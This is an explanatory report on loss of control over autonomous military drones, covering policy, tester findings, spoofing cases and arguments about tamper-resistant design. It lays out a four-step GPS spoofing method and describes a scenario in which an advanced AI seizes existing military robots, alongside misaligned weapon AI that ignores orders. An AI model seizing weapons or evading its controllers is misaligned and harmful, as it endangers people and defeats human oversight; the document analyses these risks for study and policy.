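# Loss of control over military robots: can safeguards and tamper-resistant design limit the danger?

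## What is the argument about safeguards and weak points?

Military robots are uncrewed aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and small explosive drones that do the work of armed forces. Remote operators steer many of them by radio, but some can find and attack targets on their own, and the United States is investing heavily in these. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build such systems for the whole American military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Pentagon planners wrote in targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

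An armed robot can keep fighting after the people responsible for it lose control of it. One argument is that armies will largely prevent this by protecting their robots, because no army wants an enemy to steal them. The reply is that protections against theft may work equally well against anyone who needs to stop the robot.

### The terms

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces. An ordinary example is a warship's gun that the crew switches on to shoot down incoming missiles when too many arrive too fast for people to target individually. The gun counts as autonomous even if an operator watches over it and can override it. A homing missile that an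 operator fires at a particular formation of tanks is not autonomous, because a person chose the formation. If the operator specified only "any tank of this model", that would be too general to count as choosing the target.

The ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines the term in nearly the same way and concludes that the user cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. The scope of the definition is still in dispute. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 US text referred to a "human operator" and that the 2023 text dropped the word "human". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explained that US policy does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, despite a common belief that it does. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90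 days. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a modest revision, while CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider one that would also treat software that merges sensor data, picks targets and times strikes as a weapon. The wider definition matters for takeover because an intruder who reached such software might direct many drones without touching any of them.

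*Loss of control* here means that the people responsible for a weapon cannot direct it or stop it in time. The phrase has no settled meaning elsewhere. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared its uses across several industries. They found that in defence it can refer to an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, and in aviation to a remote pilot being unable to command an unmanned aircraft. The aviation case is the everyday one, in which the radio link between pilot and drone drops out (a *lost link*) and no orders get through until it returns.

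The words "in time" matter because an operator who can shut a weapon down only after it has fired all its ammunition does not control it in any useful sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A commander can lose control of a robot at any of these stages, if he cannot see what it is doing, cannot decide fast enough, or cannot get an order to it. Loss of control in this sense is different from hitting the wrong target, since a weapon under perfect control can kill civilians on a mistaken order and a lost drone can fall harmlessly into the sea. It is also narrower than the "loss of human control and judgement" to which the ICRC objects, which happens whenever an autonomous weapon works as designed.

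A *safeguard* is a built-in feature meant to limit harm after something has gone wrong, such as a timer, an area limit or a firing lock. An earlier version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive required a simple one. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft lost its communications link, it was not to pick a target unless an authorised person had already selected it.

A *weak point* is any feature, accidental or deliberate, that lets someone disable, deceive or take over a weapon. The radio link is the obvious example, because an enemy with a strong transmitter can drown out the operator's signal (*jamming*) or replace it with a false one (*spoofing*). A safeguard can also be a weak point. For example, a receiver that accepts a "stop" order lets the owner limit harm, but it also lets an enemy who sends that order disable the weapon.

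### Four routes to loss of control

In a malfunction, a coding error, a failed sensor, a confused operator or an unforeseen situation leaves the weapon doing something its owner did not intend and cannot stop, without any enemy involvement. The U.S. Department of Defense groups all of these under "failure", together with jamming, spoofing, cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain. That grouping makes sense for a tester, who wants the weapon to work whatever the cause of trouble, but it obscures the difference between malfunction and attack. The difference matters here because hardening a weapon against intruders does nothing about ordinary bugs.

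*Hostile takeover* means that an outsider gains control of the weapon. Jamming a drone until it crashes or fooling its camera with a plywood tank doesn't count. The attacker has to make the weapon accept their orders, for instance by stealing a cryptographic key, altering the software, or planting a flaw in a component before the manufacturer installs it.

A weapon's AI may also fail to follow orders when nothing has broken and no outsider has tampered with it, because training has left it pursuing an objective that differs from what its commanders want. Researchers call this misalignment. Stix and colleagues distinguish it from what they call pure malfunction, which they argue might still occur even if misalignment were completely solved.

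Robots can also be misused by someone who holds valid authority, such as a general who sends them against his own government. Every technical check passes because he is entitled to give the orders. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to whoever holds it, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. In this case, the state has lost control of the robots, although the general still has it.

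The routes can overlap. An outsider who steals an officer's credentials has carried out a takeover, but the thief's orders will get the same result as the officer's from *authentication*, the cryptographic check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it.

### The reassuring argument

No single text lays out either side in full, and the premises that follow are a reconstruction. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, supplies several of the pieces. His paper on drone swarms, which dates from about 2018, does not join them into the argument or the reply. The reassuring side runs like this:

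1. A stolen weapon hurts its owner most. The owner loses the weapon and may then have to face it.
2. Armed forces will therefore remove the weak points through which an enemy could seize a weapon, and add safeguards in case an enemy seizes one anyway.
3. Takeover will therefore be rare, because few ways in remain.
4. The harm from any takeover will be limited, because the safeguards will cut it short.

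A reader may conclude from this that loss of control over military robots is a small danger. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on goodwill or a treaty. An army with badly protected robots endangers itself, so it has its own reason to protect them, unlike a factory that pollutes a river, which harms people downstream and has to be forced to stop.

The opening premise fits a war between two states better than it fits theft by a terrorist group. Terrorists might use stolen drones on civilians in a third country, so the owner would lose equipment and reputation while other people died. The argument still holds if the owner's share of the loss is large enough to justify the cost of good protection, which is plausible for an expensive aircraft but less clear for cheap drones. Turchin mentions an attack on a Russian base in Syria by 31 homemade drones that cost around 200 dollars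 each, and a tamper-resistant chip could add a good deal to that price. But thousands of cheap drones may run the same software and so have a *shared flaw*, one defect present in every unit. An army could tolerate the theft of one drone but not of all of them, so it has a reason to protect the software even if the hardware is disposable.

An army may also want to remove weak points but be unable to. Turchin claims that cybersecurity defences cost orders of magnitude more than attacks and still sometimes fail. If so, premise 3 is doubtful even for an army that does everything described in premise 2. But he takes this claim from other authors, and his own example is missile defence, a rather different problem, so the point needs better evidence than he gives.

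The larger gap is that all four premises concern takeover, while the conclusion concerns loss of control in general. An army has reasons to prevent malfunctions, which can kill its own soldiers, and to want an AI that follows orders. But the person with the power to install a safeguard against misuse may be the one it should restrain, and then self-interest gives no protection.

### The reply

The reply accepts that armies will harden their weapons and asks what happens when one gets loose regardless:

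1. To stop a weapon that is out of control, people have to disable it, deceive it or get an order accepted. Each of these requires a weak point.
2. A weapon with no weak points offers none to the people trying to stop it, whether they are its owners, its victims or a third country.
3. The owner could keep one way in for private use, such as a *stop command*, a signal that makes the weapon cease its attack, return or shut down.
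4. But an enemy may also learn to trigger a safeguard that the owner can trigger, so the owner's fear of the enemy is a reason to restrict that safeguard or leave it out.
5. Hardening may therefore make loss of control rarer and, when it does happen, harder to end.

Both sides could be right, because they make claims about different quantities. Stix and colleagues rank loss-of-control events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). The reassuring argument is about frequency and severity, while the reply is mostly about persistence. As a rough model, expected harm per year is the number of losses of control per year, times the harm a lost force does per hour, times the hours until someone stops it. Suppose hardening makes losses ten times rarer. If each one then lasts a hundred times longer, expected harm rises tenfold,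 but if each lasts only twice as long, it falls by four-fifths. These figures are invented, and neither argument shows which case is closer to the truth.

The claim that nobody could stop a fully hardened weapon is too strong, because people can still smash any real machine. Turchin's list of defences against drones includes guns, lasers, nets and other drones, all of which would work on a robot with flawless software. However, guns have a short range, lasers are expensive and need a clear line of sight, and a swarm can get through nets by attacking repeatedly. A more defensible claim is that only force would stop a fully hardened weapon, and that force gets expensive when there are many robots.

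The argument also applies less to safeguards that nobody has to trigger. A timer that shuts a drone down after a fixed number of hours needs no signal, so an enemy can't forge one. Hardening even helps here, because it keeps an intruder from altering the timer. The drawback is that the drone also shuts down when a battle runs longer than planned.

### The pieces in Turchin's paper

Turchin mainly asks whether drone swarms could kill most or all of humanity, which he considers unlikely. He discusses takeover as one of several ways a robotic army might turn against people in general.

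In Turchin's first takeover scenario, hackers seize a single, centrally commanded robotic army, and might also take self-driving cars, planes, home robots and power plants. He adds that such an army could also go into action by accident, as nuclear forces have nearly done. Once the army exists, he argues, the hostile program can be simple, and he writes one as a loop of a few lines: find a human, kill the human, repeat. It can be that short because the army's own engineers have already done the hard work of making machines that fly, recognise people and shoot. The remaining difficulty is getting in, which the reassuring argument expects armies to have dealt with.

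In the second scenario, a more advanced AI takes over military robots that already exist. Turchin argues that an AI that is not yet superintelligent might not have time to build its own weapons and would use those that armies had already built. He is responding to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of AI, who supposed that a superintelligent system would build its own weapons. He calls that only an assumption. This scenario is a hostile takeover in the sense defined earlier because the intruding AI comes from outside the weapon, unlike a case in which a weapon's own AI does not follow orders.

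Turchin suggests that even autonomous drones would be much safer with a few simple restrictions, such as switching off after ten hours, staying inside a defined area, and not attacking women and children. The time limit addresses his larger worry, since he thinks drones would have to operate alone for days or even years to pose a serious threat. The small drones of his day didn't need one, because their batteries lasted about ten minutes. Unlike the time limit, which needs only a clock, the rule about women and children isn't simple, because it requires software that can reliably tell people apart under fire.

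Turchin does not ask whether the limits would survive the takeovers he describes. An intruder who can rewrite a drone's program can delete a ten-hour limit stored in that program. The limit therefore has to be stored where the intruder cannot reach it, which means the safeguard depends on hardening the drone against intrusion. Turchin also lists jamming among the defences against drones, but elsewhere he predicts that better jamming will push designers towards drones that need no radio link. If he is right, exploiting this weak point will lead designers to remove it, and operators may lose their own radio channel to the drone as a result.

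### The factual questions

How much weight either side can bear depends on matters of fact:

- Do armed forces actually build weapons that resist tampering and takeover, or do cost and haste win out? How often have outsiders managed to get in?
- Can engineers remove weak points altogether, or only make them fewer and more expensive to exploit?
- Do timers, area limits and firing locks still work after control has gone, including when an intruder has reached the software that enforces them?
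- Does resistance to the enemy make a weapon harder for its owner to stop, and by how much?
- Do the answers change when the intruder is an AI system, or when the weapon's own AI does not follow orders?
- How much harm could a lost force do before someone regains control of it, or before it runs out of fuel and ammunition?

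## Do armed forces build weapons that resist tampering and takeover?

American policy has required autonomous weapons to resist tampering and takeover since 2012. *Tampering* means altering a weapon's hardware, software, data or orders without authorisation. Testers have broken into many American weapons, but confirmed takeovers in war are very rare. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, which publishes its main rules and many of its auditors' findings.

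### What American policy requires

The governing document is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which the Pentagon rewrote in 2023. Both versions require *anti-tamper measures*, design features that prevent, delay or reveal the study or alteration of a weapon by someone who holds it. Both also require protection against hackers, and both tie the amount of protection to how bad the consequences of interference would be. The wording on outsiders changed between the two:

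| | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger from outsiders | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| What testing and training must achieve | They "will ensure" that weapons work as intended | They "will provide sufficient confidence" of it |
| AI | No separate duty | AI must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing" |
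| After fielding | Retest when the weapon changes | Also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing |
| Lost or degraded radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft must not pick new targets | No such rule |

"Interfering" is broader than "loss of control" because it includes an enemy who jams or deceives a weapon without ever commanding it. Elsewhere, the newer text is narrower. In 2012, the U.S. Department of Defense wanted weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements or to takeover. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or things that commanders did not mean to attack. In 2023, the department kept the duty to minimise failures but defined it as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. That definition covers a hijacked drone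 that fires on its owner's troops, but not one that an enemy flies to their own airfield and keeps without using force on anyone. The separate duty to guard against interference still covers the theft.

The 2012 text already counted jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks defence policy.

One requirement from 2023 is in tension with the others. Before a weapon enters service, officials must confirm that its makers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety rule, but the channel that carries new software is also the one an intruder would most want to use. Authentication protects that channel only until someone steals the key or finds a flaw in the check.

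The directive defines its standards only as "appropriate" and "sufficient". It makes one senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but doesn't state any. If a team of friendly hackers needed a month to break into a drone, nobody could tell from the directive whether that drone complied. The directive also leaves out unarmed craft, although someone who hijacked a heavy cargo drone could crash it into a crowd.

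Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and they check the anti-tamper and cybersecurity features each time. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from this review, but the design requirements still apply to them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. A measure catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires that Congress be told of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration. The measure allows a classified annex, so the public might never learn which weapons were fielded without review.

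### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the 5 June order mentioned earlier, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. No updated version is publicly known, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine.

The update has to be consistent with the memorandum, which requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify one without federal knowledge and approval. This covers a supplier's off switch as well as an enemy's intrusion. The clause came a few months after a dispute, which Tan describes, between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines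 as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so the government itself should still be able to stop the systems it protects from outside interference.

In questions to the Pentagon about the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it was balancing rapid adoption against foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He also asked whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to bases in allied countries. He was describing an enemy who wants the United States blamed for an atrocity and has no interest in keeping the drone. The reassuring argument is weak when a stolen weapon kills people in a third country, but the owner would suffer politically in that case too, which partly repairs the weakness. The same political damage could make even a single cheap drone worth an enemy's effort.

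### What anti-tamper policy protects

A separate Department of Defense directive, 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), governs anti-tamper work across all American weapons. It protects "critical program information", roughly the technical secrets that give American weapons their advantage. An enemy who captured a weapon, or bought an exported one, could take it apart to learn how it works, and might then develop countermeasures, copy the technology or alter the weapon. Typical defences include encrypted memory, chips that break when someone tries to remove them, and circuits that erase the cryptographic keys when the casing opens.

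The policy calls for protections that are cost-effective and proportionate to the risk, and for anti-tamper measures only "when warranted". Each service must plan and test its own measures, and people independent of the weapon's programme must evaluate them. The National Security Agency confirms that the encryption is about as strong as the rest of the protection.

Guarding the secrets in a captured weapon is a different job from preventing takeover. Someone studying a captured drone has physical access and can spend months examining it, whereas someone attempting a takeover usually works by radio or through a network, while the drone is flying and its owner may be watching. A drone could keep all its secrets and still follow a false GPS signal, because forging the signal requires no knowledge of the drone's internals. A simple drone that authenticates every order might be very hard to take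 over even if it contains nothing worth hiding.

Protecting a machine against tampering also helps prevent takeover when an enemy can use what it learns from one machine against others. If every drone in a fleet used the same key, an enemy who extracted it from one wreck could command all the rest. Giving each drone its own key would confine the loss to that drone. A software flaw is worse because engineers can't give each drone a different program as easily as a different key. Anti-tamper measures therefore protect the drones still in the air by making such a flaw harder to find in a wreck.

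The directives leave a gap for cheap weapons. Directive 5200.47E applies to weapons that contain critical program information, and a small drone built from commercial parts may contain none. Directive 3000.09 would still require anti-tamper measures for such a drone if it is armed and at least semi-autonomous, but only to the "appropriate" degree.

### Rules outside the United States

In 2019 a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on eleven guiding principles. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire new autonomous weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists will obtain the weapons. The principle is not legally binding, and a government can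 satisfy it by considering protection against hacking and deciding that it costs too much.

At the group's concluding session in September 2026, states agreed on basic elements of a definition, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, an explainer on the talks. Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article, says the session made progress on accountability, predictability and testing but ended without consensus on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. That question went to a review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, written days before the conference opened, described the choice as whether to negotiate at all. Even an agreement to do so would only have started negotiations, so for now no treaty on autonomous weapons obliges a state to protect them from hackers.

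The Geneva agenda also left out targeting software, which is a possible route to takeover and would be covered by the wider American definition. Rabechault and Zamora report in *'A moral red line'?* that Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called the agenda's scope "very narrow" for omitting it.

Rabechault and Zamora explain that France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits partially autonomous ones. A military commander must keep "appropriate control", and a French admiral told them that the extent of this control depends on the operation and on how critical the system is. The rule governs who decides to use force, but it bears indirectly on takeover, because a weapon that waits for a human decision needs a channel to receive it, and an enemy can attack that channel.

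In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features, one of which is that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. It described acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, as the wording suggests, an army could build one that nobody can stop without breaking the proposed rule. The paper was a diplomatic proposal, and China's requirements for its own weapons are largely secret.

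### What testers have found

The most detailed public evidence on whether weapons meet such requirements is now old. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the security of weapons under development. The auditors read reports by the military's own test teams on selected weapons tested from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed testers and programme officials, but did no hacking themselves.

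Testers routinely found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons they examined. A team of two people got into one system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another team could see operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. One team made users' terminals display a message telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Many of the methods were simple. A team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several weapons used commercial software whose default passwords nobody had changed. On one programme, engineers had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

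These results come from tests, and the report does not name the weapons or present them as a random sample. Few of them would have been robots. Some programme officials dismissed certain results as unrealistic, but the GAO thought the tests were more likely to understate the problem, because the teams had limited time and did not examine everything. Many officials also believed that their systems were secure, which weakens the reassuring argument. They had every reason to remove weak points but did not know that there were any.

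A GAO follow-up in 2021 found that one cause of weak cybersecurity was the contracts. The auditors looked at contracts for five weapon programmes, and three had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, so the manufacturers weren't being paid to build in protection.

The newest GAO report, dated 14 October 2026, covers responsible AI practice and includes no attempts to break into systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each involved with one weapon or tool out of more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said its requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample,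 some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the answers about monitoring are relevant to takeover, because an intruder who slightly changes an AI system's behaviour may go unnoticed if nobody monitors it. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's independent test office, Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number. Under Directive 3000.09 this office judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have passed realistic tests that include enemy action. It now has fewer people to do this while the number of drone programmes grows, so the public will probably learn less about how well drones resist attack. Secrecy further limits the evidence, because publishing a weapon's flaws would help the enemy.

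### What enemies have managed to do

Reports of "hacked" drones cover very different events. An enemy may intercept a drone's transmissions, feed it false signals, capture it, or command it, and only the last is a hostile takeover.

In December 2009, *The Wall Street Journal* reported the best-known case of eavesdropping, in which militants in Iraq recorded live video from American Predator drones. The Predator sent its video unencrypted, so they could capture it with a commercial program that cost about 26 dollars and was made for pulling music and films out of satellite broadcasts. American troops found the recordings on captured laptops, and officials said they had no evidence that anyone had interfered with the flights. The American military had known of the gap since its operations in Bosnia in the 1990s but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. The video link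 was separate from the link that carried the pilot's orders, so intercepting the video did not give the militants control of the aircraft.

A team at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated deception in 2012, with official permission, on a small helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico. The drone used civilian GPS, whose signals carried no authentication. The attack had several steps:

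1. The spoofer transmitted a copy of the GPS signals, timed to match the real ones at the drone's position.
2. It raised the power until the drone's receiver locked on to the copy.
3. It shifted the timing little by little, so that the position which the receiver calculated drifted away from the true one.
4. The autopilot corrected an error that did not exist. The false signals indicated that the hovering drone was rising, so the autopilot made it descend.

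In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (2014), Kerns, Shepard and colleagues claimed only rudimentary control of a drone. Their target was a civilian machine in a known place, and military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals that an outsider cannot easily forge. The team also deceived the drone about its position without getting it to accept any orders. The distinction between deceiving a drone and commanding it is less clear when a small drone is itself the bomb, because it has no separate trigger and anyone who can falsify its position has some power over what it hits.

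Ukraine has used spoofing on a large scale against the Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone of Iranian design that flies to preset coordinates. One night in late November 2024, the Ukrainian air force counted 188 incoming drones. It said it had shot down 76 and lost track of nearly a hundred more, probably because of electronic warfare, while five flew into Belarus. These figures come from one side, and some of the drones that vanished may have been decoys or may have crashed for other reasons. Sending a Shahed off course takes far less precision than sending it to a chosen target, and the great majority of recorded cases in Ukraine involve drones sent off course.

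The most disputed case is the RQ-170, a secret American reconnaissance drone that Iran acquired in December 2011 and showed on television largely intact. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which left it on autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS positions until it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Sceptics doubted that Iran could forge encrypted GPS signals, though jamming them might have made the receiver fall back on the open civilian signal if its designers had allowed that. Public evidence does not settle whether Iran captured the drone by deception or merely collected a lost aircraft, but in neither account did the drone accept Iranian orders as genuine.

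Anti-tamper measures such as encryption can protect the data in a drone's computer, but they cannot stop someone who captures the drone from copying the shape of its wings. Iran displayed a copy of the RQ-170 in 2014, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone and traced its design to the same aircraft.

Full takeover is easiest to document on civilian machines. In 2016 the security researcher Nils Rodday showed that he could use a cheap radio chip to command a quadcopter worth tens of thousands of dollars, of a type that police forces used. The chip that carried the operator's commands could encrypt them, but the manufacturer had left encryption off because it slowed the drone's responses, so Rodday could send commands of his own.

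There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy taking over an armed military aircraft and firing its weapons. Claims that smaller drones have been taken over are common in Ukraine and hard to check. In April 2025, for example, *Forbes* described Russian reports that Ukrainian drones were carrying malicious software, which supposedly damaged the equipment of anyone who tried to study or reuse a captured drone and could even let Ukraine take the drone back. If the reports are true, the software was an anti-tamper measure. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that takeovers do not happen, because an army that lost drones this way would want to hide it, and a hijacked drone that crashes looks much like a jammed one from the ground.

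### How designers have responded in Ukraine

Jamming destroys far more drones in Ukraine than takeover attempts do. The British research institute RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare. Both armies soon began to fly drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which enemy transmitters cannot jam. Others have software that keeps them operating when the radio link fails. Tan describes the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, in which operators chose the targets but the drones could adjust their course and complete the attack without a signal. The Russian V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

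Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said in June 2026 that ten of his drones had used AI to find and kill Russian soldiers while cut off from their communications link, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the attack took place two years earlier near Bakhmut and killed at least two people. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so his account of how well they work is not neutral.

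The other report concerns a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Investigators found an Nvidia computer and cameras in the wreckage but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had flown fully autonomously. According to Outlook India's summary, a *New York Times* investigation found that people had directed the drone to the petrol station and that software had then chosen the specific target, probably propane tanks. Both accounts could be true if the operators programmed the destination before launch.

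A drone without an antenna is about as safe from takeover by radio as a drone can be. An enemy would have to deceive its cameras, tamper with it before launch or corrupt its software at the factory. But its own operators cannot reach it by radio either. Both armies adopted the design so that their drones would still reach the target under jamming, and the resistance to takeover seems to have been a by-product.

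An enemy may be able to tamper with some future weapons through their sensors alone, without radio contact. Homeland Security Newswire distinguishes AI with fixed training from AI that keeps learning in use, and notes that an enemy could distort how the learning kind adapts by showing it misleading sights. None of the drones in the Ukrainian reports is known to keep learning in use.

### Does it pay to protect a cheap drone?

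As noted earlier, an army can bear to lose one cheap drone but not a whole fleet with a shared flaw, and some invented figures show how much this difference affects whether protection is worth buying. Suppose a drone costs 500 dollars and a tamper-resistant chip adds 50. Chips for 100,000 drones would cost 5 million dollars, the price of 10,000 more drones. If the enemy would otherwise take over one drone in a thousand, and each theft does 5,500 dollars of damage, including the loss of the drone, the chips prevent 550,000 dollars of loss, and a commander would rather have the extra drones. Now suppose a shared flaw could give the enemy 20,000 drones at once. The loss would be 110 million dollars, and the chips would be worth buying if the chance of such a takeover were above roughly one in twenty. Nobody knows that chance, and an army that has never suffered a mass takeover will be tempted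 to assume it is near zero.

American policy currently favours building drones quickly and in large numbers. An internal memorandum of 30 November 2026 gives the planned Autonomous Warfare Command the mission of building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than what the enemy loses or spends to stop them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is to begin work by October 2027. The team setting it up will also try a new procurement method that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). These priorities don't rule out good security, but a security chip that added a tenth to the price of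 each drone would need strong support within the programme.

A related order, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, covers the systems that shoot drones down. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its terms. Officials should take days or weeks to let a tested system operate and connect to military networks, the stage at which they normally weigh its cybersecurity. Commanders must consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system, and each service must use other services' completed checks to speed up its own approvals. There is a good case for this, since soldiers under drone attack may die waiting for approval, and a quick process can also deliver security fixes sooner. But if one office misses a flaw, the others may approve the same system without looking again.

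New Pentagon software rules, which took effect on 8 September 2026, also have both benefits and risks for security. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. The rules also direct the services to reuse existing software before writing their own. More people have checked reused code for faults, and one repair can serve every weapon that contains it, but any fault they all missed is also present in every one of those weapons.

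Armies act in their own interest, as the reassuring argument supposes, but they act fastest on losses they can see. In Ukraine, jamming brought down drones every day, and engineers on both sides found ways around it within months. A flaw that permits takeover causes no losses until somebody exploits it. The Predator's video link stayed unencrypted for more than a decade after the military learned of the problem, and the Pentagon made encryption a priority only after recordings of the video turned up on enemy laptops.

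## Can the weak points be removed?

Engineers can remove whole classes of flaw from a drone's ordinary software and prove mathematically that those flaws are gone. They cannot yet do the same for the machine-learning software that recognises targets, and proving software correct does not stop an enemy who has stolen a cryptographic key or who forges a GPS signal. So even if an army repaired every flaw it knew about, its drones would still have weak points.

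### Klincewicz's argument

The philosopher Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argued that a weapon clever enough to behave well in war would be too complex to secure. He was answering the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks that robots could fight more lawfully than soldiers do. Soldiers panic, tire and sometimes act outside the chain of command. Arkin proposed a robot with an "ethical governor", a program that checks each use of force against the laws of war and the mission's own rules, and blocks it if it fails the check. Klincewicz replied in six steps:

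1. To apply such rules, a robot has to work out which facts about its situation matter.
2. It also has to recognise what is in front of it, including an enemy who is trying to look like a civilian.
3. Only enormously complex software could do both.
4. The more complex a program is, the more bugs it tends to have.
5. Some bugs let an intruder take control.
6. The harm from hijacked weapons would far outweigh the benefit of machines that always follow orders, so armies should never deploy them.

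Klincewicz illustrates the first step with a story by Daniel Dennett about a robot that has to fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and explodes. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while the robot is still deducing that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can identify irrelevant facts but runs out of time identifying them. People pick out what matters with little effort. Philosophers call the difficulty of making a computer do this the *frame problem*.

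The fifth step is easiest to see in a *buffer overflow*. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but does not check how much arrives. If an attacker sends too much, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the computer may run it as instructions.

Klincewicz also saw a conflict within the 2012 American directive. He argued that minimising unintended engagements takes complex software, and that complex software undermines the anti-tamper measures the directive also requires.

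The premise about bugs generally holds. Klincewicz goes further and claims that hackers can break into any computer system, so autonomous weapons "will be hacked and hijacked" if armies deploy them. The historical cases he cites, the Predator and the RQ-170, are weak evidence for this because neither is a confirmed takeover.

His last step also assumes that hacked weapons would do more harm than soldiers who break the laws of war. He admits in a note that he takes this for granted and that a proper defence would need numbers. Soldiers commit crimes in most wars, whereas there is no confirmed case of a hijacked military aircraft firing its weapons. But one shared flaw could let an attacker take over a whole fleet at once. The danger is greater because hijacked robots would carry out a stranger's monstrous order, which a soldier might refuse.

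Klincewicz considered cutting the weapon's communications to keep hackers out, but thought that such a weapon would suit only stable, predictable places, such as open desert or sea. Drones without a radio link now fly in Ukraine, which is neither stable nor predictable, although people still seem to choose the destination before launch. Attackers could also still get in through the cameras or the supply chain, and Klincewicz conceded that the weapon might still need GPS.

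### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

The best evidence against Klincewicz comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. Its main tool was *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification. The proof covers every possible input, including those that testers cannot get to. Software checks each step of the proof, so people do not have to trust that the mathematician made no mistakes.

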